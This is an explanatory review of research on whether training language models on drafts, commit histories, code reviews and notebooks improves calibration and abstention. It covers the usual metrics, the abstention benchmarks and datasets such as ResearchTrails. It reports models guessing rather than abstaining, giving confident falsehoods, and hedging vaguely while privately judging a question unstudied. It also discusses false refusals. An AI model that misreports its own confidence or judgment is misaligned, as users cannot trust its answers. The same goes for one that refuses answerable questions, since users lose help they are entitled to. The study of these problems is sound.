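# Training language models on drafts, revision histories and dead ends: does it teach them to handle uncertainty?

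## What process records are, and how uncertainty is measured

Large language models learn to write by predicting existing text, most of which is finished work, such as published papers, released programs and proofs in their final order. Writers usually remove false starts before they publish. But some kinds of work leave a fuller record of the process, and a small body of research examines what happens when developers train models on it. One hope is that these models would handle uncertainty better by stating confidence that matches their accuracy, declining questions they cannot answer, and leaving unsettled questions open.

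A case from number theory shows how far the trail can differ from the result. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie at most 70,000,000 apart, the first finite bound of its kind. An online group of mathematicians, the Polymath8 project, then worked the figure down in public. Participants, writing under the collective name Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, recount how they reached 4,680 and then, after James Maynard had found a simpler method that gave 600, joined forces with him and reached 246. (The bound has fallen since. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists a proof of 186 by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra from August 2026.)

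The Polymath8 project's wiki page *Bounded gaps between primes* logs participants' progress in a table of dated values, with notation for doubt. One question mark means a value is unconfirmed or conditional, two mark the theoretical limit of an analysis, strikethrough marks a value that rested on a retracted computation, and bold marks the best bound in which participants had high confidence. On 5 June, a value of 34,429 for one key parameter was posted as provisional because the calculation neglected an error term; a later note confirms that the error was small enough. On 7 June, problems in a preprint invalidated many results. On 16 June, someone tried to make one step of the argument more efficient, and the comment beside it ends "unfortunately, it did not work". Unlike the finished paper, which presents a bound and its proof, the table records how doubtful a claim was and what later became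 of it.

A *process record* is a record of work as it happened, including changes, objections, failed attempts and abandoned ideas. *Final-only data* is training text that shows only the finished result. A *dead end* is an approach that someone tried and abandoned.

Five kinds of process record matter most here. A version diff shows line by line what changed between two saved versions of a file, often with a short message from the programmer who changed it. A code review thread contains the comments in which colleagues question a proposed change, along with the replies and revisions that follow. A lab notebook is a dated log of what an experimenter did and saw, ideally including failed runs. In a collaborative proof discussion, mathematicians post partial ideas and correct one another; *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) classed only 14% of the 174 comments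 in one small Polymath discussion as proof. A retracted hypothesis consists of a claim and its author's later withdrawal of it.

Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that data containing only finished work leaves out much of what mathematicians do. The usual dataset pairs a theorem with its proof and omits the intermediate conjectures, the search for counterexamples and the analogies with other theorems. The textbooks and articles that models learn from often omit these too. They recommend data built around George Pólya's idea of a "motivated proof", which shows the reader why each step was worth trying. Their argument is about making models useful to working mathematicians, and it could be right even if such data did not improve calibration.

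### Where the records enter training

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring method grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

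What a process record could teach a model depends on the training stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a diff like any other text, while the same diff rewritten as an SFT example shows the model how to respond. RL may reinforce or erase what the earlier stages taught, depending on how responses are scored. If only correct final answers are rewarded, the model gets no reward for honestly saying that a question remains open.

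A *reasoning trace* is the text a reasoning model writes while working toward an answer. Developers train these models largely with RL. Traces often contain *backtracking*, where the model abandons its current line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They also contain many *hedges*, words or phrases like "perhaps" or "I think" that signal doubt. Counting hedges is an easy but imperfect way to measure uncertainty, because a model can write "perhaps" whether its answer is right or wrong.

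Users need *productive uncertainty*, which has three parts: confidence that matches accuracy, abstention when no answer is available, and a clear statement of what remains open and what would settle it. A model can have any of these without the others. For example, a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is calibrated, even though it may never abstain. If a model replies only "I don't know" to every unanswerable question, it abstains whenever it should but doesn't explain what information is missing.

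### Calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) defines confidence as a model's estimated probability that its answer is correct. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Researchers can estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, from how often its repeated attempts agree, or by asking the model. Yoon and colleagues asked models to choose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

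Three measures are standard. For *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort the N answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size nₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The *Brier score* works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

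Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_correct > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_correct = p_wrong)

Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and six are correct. The answers form one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. If the model gives the same ten answers at 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and ECE drops to 0. The Brier score drops to (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. AUROC is 0.5 both times because every correct answer ties with every wrong one, so the model's confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

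The reverse can also happen. If the model gives 95% confidence to the six correct answers and 85% to the four wrong ones, it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six correct, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

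Yoon and colleagues found something close to the last row in practice. On multiple-choice tests, models without reasoning training tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when they had to choose the nearest one. The options gave the models a clue about whether they were right, which raised their AUROC without making them less overconfident.

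The measures can also rank two real models differently. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-4 had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.084 against 0.129) but also a lower AUROC (0.675 against 0.769), so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average but was less useful for picking out errors. GLM-4 also had the better Brier score (0.137 against 0.176). Some of that lead may reflect accuracy, since GLM-4 got 81% of the questions right and Qwen2.5-Instruct 72%. In a training experiment, new data that makes a model more accurate can therefore improve its Brier score even if its confidence is no better calibrated and no better at picking out errors.

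### Abstention

*Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer because the question cannot be reliably resolved. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question can't be answered without the dog's weight. Missing context is one of six situations the test covers. The others are questions with no known answer, false premises, questions whose answer has changed since the model's training, matters of opinion, and requests where the user's intent is unclear. Only the questions with no known answer resemble open research problems, so a good average over all six may be a poor guide to how a model handles such problems.

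Two rates describe the behavior:

Abstention recall = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

False refusal rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

A *false refusal is* an abstention on a question the model could have answered. Tests usually can't establish what the model could have answered, only that a question has an answer, so they count every abstention on an answerable question as a false refusal. If a model abstains on 12 of 20 unanswerable questions and on 8 of 80 answerable ones, its abstention recall is 60% and its false refusal rate is 10%. Either figure alone is easy to game, because a model that always abstains has 100% recall and one that never abstains has a 0% false refusal rate.

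Kirichenko and colleagues report recall and check it against precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. In the example, precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the model behaved the same way but faced 800 answerable questions instead of 80, its 10% false refusal rate would produce 80 wrong abstentions, and precision would fall to 13%.

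### Leaving a question open

Mathematicians have an established way of reporting that they are stuck. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration on magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one. The collaborators took the 4,694 simplest equational laws for such an operation, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and worked out for every pair whether the first law implies the second. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof or refutation of each of the 22,028,942 implications. When they restricted the question to finite magmas, only the implication from law E677 to law E255 and its mirror image remained unresolved.

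They tentatively conjecture that E677 does not imply E255 for finite magmas. A single finite magma that satisfies E677 but not E255 would prove this. They had already refuted the implication for magmas in general, but the finite case seems "immune" to most of the techniques they developed. Their account is as honest as "I don't know" but far more useful to another mathematician, who learns which way they lean and how firmly, what has failed, and what to look for.

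Most abstention tests cannot distinguish the two replies. Kirichenko and colleagues use a second model to judge whether a response is an abstention, and it outputs only yes or no. A bare "I don't know" and the full account of E677 would both get a yes.

The single label also hides errors. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, point out that a model can be right that a passage lacks the answer but wrong about why. They therefore have the model name the missing information, so that someone can check the claim. In one of their examples, the passage gives the band Metallica's 2004 earnings as $43.1 million, thanks to a tour, and the question asks how much the band earned from the tour. One run of the model accepted the figure. Another labelled the passage insufficient because it did not separate tour income from other income. The reference label is "sufficient", though the objection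 has some merit.

Their method takes five such statements of what is missing, picks the most typical one, and has a stronger model check whether the passage contains that information. It judged whether the passage had enough information more accurately than two earlier methods on nine of eleven datasets. On FaithEval, where the passage lacks the needed detail, it scored 58%, while the better of the two earlier methods scored 78%. So naming a gap and correctly detecting one are partly separate skills, even in this easy setting, where the passage either contains the answer or doesn't.

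Testing how a model handles open research questions requires knowing which questions are open. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from papers that a conference had newly accepted, which is decent evidence that nobody had answered them before. The papers came out after the models were trained, and the models' searches excluded them. Each model answered each question twice, in fresh sessions with the same literature, once as it would for a researcher and once with a forced yes or no on whether the question had been studied. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied when forced to choose, but said so plainly in 8% of its ordinary answers.

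Most of the other replies hedged. A typical one, from GPT-6 Sol, opened "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." All six systems in the main test showed a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between their judgments and their ordinary answers, and across 22 models the gap tended to grow with general capability. In 88 to 100% of cases where the models had the paper that answered a question, they said plainly that the question had been studied.

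A measure that counted hedges would have scored these replies as suitably cautious, but the accurate reply was a plain "nobody has studied this". The models had mostly reached that judgment but then worded it vaguely. When Zyskind built the reply from a template that stated the model's own judgment first and then what the closest paper left unanswered, Astra's share of plain statements rose from 8% to 95%. The study measures whether a model's reply states that a question is open, but not whether the model can identify what would settle it.

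The nearest measurements of that come from tests of experiment planning. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which a red and a blue ball change color when they collide and change back when they collide again. The balls might be swapping colors, or each might be flipping independently. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, since a swap would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which is consistent with a swap. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) grades this skill from 0 to 2, with full marks only for an experiment that directly tests the mechanism the model has said is in question.

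A model can run a good experiment and still not use the result. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments and then committed to a diagnosis. They only weakly preferred experiments that could separate rival causes, but in 91% of sessions they ran at least one such experiment before committing. The diagnosis was right in 30% of those sessions.

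## Why records of unfinished work might teach uncertainty, and why they might not

One reason to train models on records of unfinished work is that journals leave much of it out. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that publishing favors conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. In their running example, the search for solid battery electrolytes, several groups may test a family of materials and give up on it without anyone publishing a negative result. A model trained on journals learns how scientists write once the doubt is gone. Adding more journal papers would not help, because they have all been selected in the same way.

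The paper concludes that such a corpus "cannot teach how and when to abandon a hypothesis". This is too strong, since published text also includes retractions, failed replications and histories of wrong turns, though a typical paper contains none of these. The paper is about discovery and measures neither calibration nor abstention, so a separate argument is needed to show that the filter leads to overconfidence.

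In an invented example, researchers write 100 hypotheses in their notebooks, 20 of which are true, and test them all. Journals publish the 20 true ones and 5 false ones that passed their tests by luck. The other 75 appear only in the notebooks. So 80% of the published hypotheses are true, compared with 20% of all 100 in the notebooks.

Confidence of 80% is right for the published claims, and 20% is right for the notebook hypotheses. A model trained only on papers makes a mistake when it is asked about an untested idea and treats it as a published claim. If it gives all 100 hypotheses 80% confidence, its ECE is 0.60 and its Brier score is 0.52. At 20% confidence, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16. A model that gave published claims 20% confidence would score just as badly as the first, so a model needs both kinds of text and must distinguish between the two kinds of claim.

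So far, the model has learned only the overall failure rate from the notebooks, and it could have learned that from one review article stating that four in five hypotheses in the field fail. If it gives every hypothesis the same confidence, its AUROC stays at 0.5, the level of chance. To do better, it has to learn which hypotheses tend to fail, and most of the evidence on that is in the 75 that were never published.

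### Predicting before the outcome is known

Authors write a paper after they know the result. They usually state it in the abstract, and in the introduction they present the hypothesis that survived. In the invented field, the test succeeded in all 25 published papers, so a model predicting what follows a hypothesis does best if it predicts success every time. In the notebooks, success follows a hypothesis 25 times in 100, and the model must predict the next entry from what the experimenter had written so far, which doesn't include the outcome.

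Two of Bisht and colleagues' suggestions would produce text in which predictions come before results. They want public reviews of research proposals, which reviewers write before any results exist. They also want AI systems that do science to register each hypothesis in a public repository before running a simulation or laboratory test. They aim to teach scientific judgment and preserve failures, but training on either record would also make a model predict an outcome before seeing it.

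Presenting a record in chronological order does not help teach uncertainty if the outcome appears elsewhere in the training data. A model that has memorized the final Polymath bound of 246 can use it to predict much of the 2013 log. The argument for training on such records is strongest for obscure projects whose outcomes appear nowhere else in the data.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) proposes a design for training data based on this idea. Each record would hold the state of an investigation, the available options, the option the researchers chose, what they then observed, and how the state changed. The data should keep malformed questions, failed replications, contradictory evidence and abandoned branches. One training objective has the model predict the researchers' next step. Another, which is closer to practice in changing one's mind, has it predict the revised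 state from the old state, the step and the observation.

They add that the record must show why something failed. An experiment with too few samples may be worth repeating, while one that would give the same result under either hypothesis needs replacing. If the notebook says only "inconclusive" for both, a model could learn to repeat useless experiments or to drop good ones. Yang and colleagues provide equations and a reference algorithm for this, but they don't compare models trained with and without the abandoned branches. There is also no general figure for how much failure data is enough. Bisht and colleagues note that the amount depends on how many failures precede a success in a given field.

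### The author's doubt and the model's

Next-token training rewards a model for matching what people wrote. An author's doubt reflects the author's own knowledge, and the model may have learned more or less than the author knew.

The usual training loss, log loss, charges the model −ln q for each token, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose notebook entries of a certain kind continue with a success a share p of the time, and the model gives success probability q. Its average loss is

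L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. With p = 0.25, as in the invented notebooks, a model that predicts 25% has an average loss of 0.56, and one that predicts 99% has a loss of 3.46. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast scores worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Log loss is more practical, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, because it needs only the probability of the text that occurred, and nobody could list all the texts that might have.

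The "true probability" here is a frequency in the training text. Suppose experimenters write "this should work" before 60% of their trials, and 25% of trials succeed. A model trained with log loss learns both frequencies, but nothing in the loss lowers the first to match the second. When the model writes its own notebook, it will therefore write "this should work" as often as the experimenters did. Models copy expressions of doubt in the same way. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on Classical Chinese alone, and it used the humble set phrases of court officials more often on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

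Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse the problem formally in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on records of the expert's choices that leave out what the expert knew. When predicting the expert's behaviour, the model gives each box a probability of ½ and, once it is given the expert's choice, correctly predicts the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random but still predicts the prize with certainty, although the right probability is ½. Every choice in its training data led to the prize, so it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, even though it lacks the expert's knowledge.

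A language model that writes "the second approach will work" could make the same mistake, taking its own sentence as evidence, if the people who wrote such sentences had usually just seen the approach work. Ortega and colleagues' formal remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize is. They add that the problem shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. This favors process records over finished work alone, because a good notebook includes the test result that prompted a choice of method, while a paper presents only the choice. A model trained on such notebooks can learn to tie its confidence to evidence on the page.

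A second reply is that the model sees authors' doubt as words, but its own ignorance shows up in its probabilities, which can be well calibrated without anyone training for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated across four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence.

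Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its favorite answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Pretraining should make such an easy adjustment, but only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove the link between calibration and the absence of such easy improvements, and support the remaining steps with weaker proofs and experiments.

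Base models learn something about the limits of their own knowledge from ordinary text, so records of unfinished work could extend that to questions about what will work. But calibration failed when models reasoned step by step before answering, and also after RL-based instruction training. Records of unfinished work are long and winding, so they resemble step-by-step reasoning more than one-sentence answers. Even a model with calibrated probabilities may not express uncertainty in words.

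*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors and plenty of honest "I don't know"s. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, so if that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound concerns facts with no pattern to learn, though. The outcome of an experiment is seldom that arbitrary, and past failures of similar experiments give some information about it.

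When developers build SFT examples, they can also correct for the gap between what the author knew and what the model knows. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) uses invented facts to teach a model to say "I don't know", because the model might have learned any real fact in pretraining. The trainers control how often the model sees each invented fact and teach it to abstain on the ones it has rarely seen. Developers don't have that control with real notebooks, but they could test what a model already knows and drop or relabel entries that express doubt about things it knows.

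### When guessing pays

Process records might teach a model to recognize when it doesn't know something, but developers then train it further and choose between versions by their test scores. If an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer, this selection favors versions that guess, regardless of what the model learned from the records.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that removes this incentive. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, with t stated in the question. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score for answering is

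p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

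The position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) applies the same rule to published results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models date from 2024, but the reversal in the ranking doesn't depend on their age.

| Policy | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
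| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is much more accurate than Claude 3 Sonnet, but it scores lower once each error loses a point. Under that penalty, never answering scores higher than any of the models. To do better than that, a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts must exceed t, which is 50% here, and the best model, o1-preview, reaches only 47%. Ravikumar therefore wants leaderboards to publish scores across the whole range of t, together with abstention rates, calibration measures and separate results for questions where abstaining is correct.

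Ravikumar argues more broadly that three separate findings all suggest models lack the ability to abstain. One is a theorem that certain systems that reason consistently must make endless errors unless they can, in effect, say "I don't know". Ravikumar concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to today's language models, and the scoring argument does not depend on it. Another finding, more relevant to training, is Yin and colleagues' result that RL on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools. A habit of always producing an answer may therefore spread well beyond the questions on which it was rewarded.

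Ravikumar also points out, as an objection to the paper's own case, that several companies have improved abstention through later training without any change to the leaderboards. Ravikumar would stop calling scoring reform a prerequisite if such training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention test. The objection matters here because leaderboards influence which model a company releases, not the model's weights. The rewards used in RL do change the weights, and a company can fix those rewards on its own.

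The best argument for process records is that the threshold rule takes p, the model's estimate of its chance of being right, as given. A model that follows the rule perfectly will still answer when it shouldn't if it assigns an 80% chance to guesses that are right 20% of the time. Good scoring rewards accurate confidence, and process records are one possible way for a model to learn it. But neither proposal gives a model extra credit for stating what would settle the question, and Ravikumar leaves the scoring of long answers unsolved.

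### What the records leave out

The argument from order depends on notebooks and code histories showing what people thought at the time. Yang and colleagues, who want to train on such material, warn that it often omits alternatives or includes rationalizations written afterwards. Either fault weakens the argument. If a programmer tries four fixes and records only the one that worked, the model is trained on what looks like a successful first attempt. If the programmer writes in the commit message, after the tests have passed, that the cause was obvious, then knowledge of the outcome has shaped the recorded reasoning, as it does in a paper.

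Gaps in the records also distort the base rate. Suppose researchers in the invented field record all 20 true hypotheses but only 40 of the 80 false ones, because they dropped the rest within an hour. Then 20 of the 60 hypotheses in the notebooks are true, or 33%, when the real figure is 20%. That is still much closer than the journals' 80%. An incomplete record can be worth using, provided it doesn't omit what the model needs to learn.

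Yang and colleagues suggest labeling each record with its source, so that models are not trained on tidy retrospectives as if they were dated logs. They would add simulated investigations, in which the true mechanism is known and one can check what the rejected options would have led to, though the simulations would reflect their designers' assumptions. They would also let models choose experiments and get the results from an environment instead of writing the results themselves.

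Registering hypotheses in advance deals with rationalization more directly, since nobody can adjust a dated prediction to fit a later result. Bisht and colleagues think AI systems could do this easily by registering each hypothesis automatically. But the resulting archive might be repetitive. When they asked for ten new hypotheses about a materials paper, one model gave the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten different models together gave only 3.6. Some knowledge would also be missing from any written record, such as an experienced chemist's sense that a curve looks wrong.

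### Telling learning from imitation

A model that has learned the limits of its knowledge can write the same sentence as one that has learned to sound doubtful. The two should behave differently when the model and the author know different things. One test would use questions from old notebooks, including some that puzzled the author but were settled by later work, and others that the author was sure about because of a result the model has never seen. A model that tracks its own knowledge should be confident about the first group and doubtful about the second, while one that imitates the author's confidence should do the opposite.

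A simpler test could follow Chen and colleagues, who compared real historical events with invented ones described in similar wording. The invented events were less predictable to their model by a factor of 2.4, so the model distinguished them internally to some extent, but the doubt it expressed in writing did not reflect this difference. If records of unfinished work teach more than phrasing, a model trained on them should express more doubt about the invented events, including on subjects and in styles that the records never covered.

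Another check is to force an answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when the "Unknown" option was removed from questions on which models had chosen it, they got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. When the models were asked why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of their explanations were that the question was unanswerable, so self-reports are a poor guide. The result does not prove that every abstention was a mistake, because under the threshold rule a model with 66% confidence should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3.

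The question should therefore state the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, so that evaluators can check whether the model adjusts. As the confidence threshold t rises, a model with usable confidence should abstain more often, and more than a fraction t of the answers it still gives should be correct. There is no reason to expect either result from a model that has only learned cautious phrases.

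The most direct experiment would train three copies of a model on the same notebooks. The first would get them in order, the second would get the outcome of each experiment first, and the third would get them in order with every hedge deleted. Each copy would then be given unfinished notebooks written after its training and estimate the chance that the next experiment in each will work. If predicting before seeing the outcome matters, the first copy should beat the second on the Brier score and AUROC. A model that had learned only the base rate would give every experiment the same 25% chance, so it could not distinguish likely successes from likely failures. If models learn uncertainty from the failures rather than the wording, the third copy should do about as well as the first.

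## What commits, reviews, notebooks and proof discussions record

An experiment like that needs records that give a date, a reason and an outcome for every attempt, but public records seldom have all three. Programmers leave the most material, but they save their changes more reliably than the test results that prompted them. The people who turn these records into training text discard more, including some passages where someone expressed doubt.

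### Commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of open programming models, describes a collection of 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories (projects stored with their histories) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The developers chose repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), 10 copies by other users, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance.

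The developers turned each commit into a prediction task. The model receives the commit message, the project's README file, its directory structure and the five files that a keyword search ranks as most relevant, all as they stood before the change. It must predict which files the programmer changed and how. After the developers removed duplicates, the tasks came to about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 6 trillion tokens in the pretraining corpus.

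This format teaches a model to carry out a change that someone has already decided on. Programmers usually write the message once they have a fix, so the model gets the diagnosis first and never has to estimate whether the fix will work. The collection stores each commit's merge status, which indicates whether the project accepted the change, but the task doesn't include predicting it.

Each commit is also a separate training example. Suppose a programmer adds a cache on Monday and removes it on Thursday because it returned old data. The model gets two unconnected tasks, each with a correct answer, and nothing marks Monday's change as a mistake. To show the dead end, whoever builds the training set would have to put both commits, in order, into one example. The repository's history makes that possible, unless the programmer combined the week's commits into one before merging them, as many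 do.

Quality filters can remove other traces of failed attempts. For ordinary code files, the *Seed-Coder* developers trained a model to score quality and dropped roughly the lowest tenth. Their criteria penalize large blocks of commented-out code and leftover debugging statements, though these are often all that remains of an abandoned attempt. Their filter for web pages gave forums low scores for untidy formatting, even where the content was valuable, and the developers tried to correct this bias.

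### Code reviews

Reviewers are supposed to question a change, so their comments should contain more doubt than commit messages do. One widely used dataset has 117,739 training pairs, each consisting of a comment and the diff it refers to. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, drew 383 pairs at random. Two people judged whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone, and decided that 184 of the comments (48%) were not.

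In 61 of these pairs of diffs and review comments, the comment depended on something outside the diff, such as another part of the file or an earlier comment. The record omits information the reviewer had, as in the example of the prize and the frog. The paper argues that a model trained on such pairs learns to "guess a review rather than to infer it from its input".

Another 98 comments, including 56 questions and 32 remarks, didn't ask for a change. The remaining 25 comments were too vague to act on, and in five of them the reviewer was unsure whether there was a problem.

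All of these are poor examples for a tool that writes review comments, but the 56 questions and five expressions of doubt, 16% of the sample, may be among its most useful comments for teaching uncertainty. A team that cleans the data to keep only comments that request a change would delete them. Keeping them unchanged would not help much either, because each pair ends with the comment. The training data would include a reviewer's question about whether a lock is needed but not the programmer's reply or the revised code, so a model could learn to ask questions without learning how they are answered.

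Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend giving models the rest of the thread, code from elsewhere in the project and automated test results. If the context is still insufficient, they would let the model abstain or request more information. They also tried to find the bad pairs automatically, with little success. When given both the comment and the diff, GPT-4o-mini rejected about 350 of the 383 pairs, nearly twice as many as the human reviewers had. A model newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, might do better, but it would still need instructions on whether an honest question counts as noise.

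### Research code

Commits in a research project can show which ideas the researchers tried before they wrote the paper. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such histories, called ResearchTrails, in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*. They began with about 15,000 papers published between 2022 and 2025 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

Their software first looked for a GitHub link in each paper's main text and kept the repository only if its README contained the paper's full title. About 5,000 papers passed. It then required at least five commits before the paper came out, spread over at least 30 days, and at least two commit messages with research-related words, which left 677 papers. More than half of the 5,000 failed because their repositories had fewer than five commits, either in total or before the paper appeared, as happens when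 researchers upload their code only once it is finished.

For the remaining projects, the software stored the text of each new source file and the diffs that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the commits in chronological order, along with the paper's title and abstract, and grouped them into research decisions. For example, if three commits changed a component called a router, updated a training script and plotted the results, the model might group them into one decision to study the new router as an alternative to the old one. It classed each commit as irrelevant, part of one or more decisions, or uncertain. Later commits could resolve the uncertain cases.

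Finally, the software checked that every code excerpt cited as evidence matched the stored history exactly, and rejected decisions with no valid excerpt. This check catches invented code, but it can't show that the researchers saw the change as a decision. Gong and colleagues then dropped projects with fewer than five decisions, leaving 599, about 4% of the original papers.

These projects contain 117,852 commits, of which 57% were irrelevant to any research decision. The rest yielded 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. By the end of the recorded history, 76.3% of the decisions were still in effect (*retained*), 12.1% had been replaced by a later choice (*superseded*), and 11.5% had been dropped without a clear replacement (*abandoned*). That makes about 1,500 abandoned decisions, two or three per project.

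The shares are rough. Under the labeling instructions, a decision counts as retained unless the history shows that it ended, so an idea that failed but stayed in the code looks like a success. The other two labels are also hard to tell apart. In a project on activation functions, the researchers tested a network called VGG-19 and then switched to another type. The list of decisions labels the VGG-19 test superseded, but the project summary includes it among "unproductive explorations" that the researchers abandoned.

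A larger gap is that records can omit why researchers dropped an idea. One project sped up AI models by merging similar tokens. On 27 January 2024, the researchers tried giving tokens different weights when merging them, and later abandoned the idea. On 9 April, they began deleting the most redundant text tokens instead of merging them, and on 13 May they went back to merging. The entries describe each change and give its date and the number of supporting excerpts, but not the reason for it. The researchers may have dropped the weighting because it hurt accuracy or because they needed the time for something else. A model should lower its confidence in the idea only in the first case.

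ResearchTrails has no field that records why a decision ended, and Gong and colleagues don't count how often a commit message gives a reason. Their instructions forbid the labeling model from inventing motives or failed experiments. That keeps false explanations out of the data, but it leaves many abandoned decisions unexplained.

The software may discard some of the explanations. Many researchers work in computational notebooks, which hold code together with its output. The software keeps the code but removes the output, because rerunning a notebook can change it even when the code stays the same. For log files, it keeps only details such as the file's name and size. If the researchers abandoned an idea because accuracy dropped, the accuracy figure could have been in the removed output or in a log. A version of the dataset meant to teach calibration would need to keep such results and place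 them before the decisions they prompted.

### Drafts, proofs and mathematical discussion

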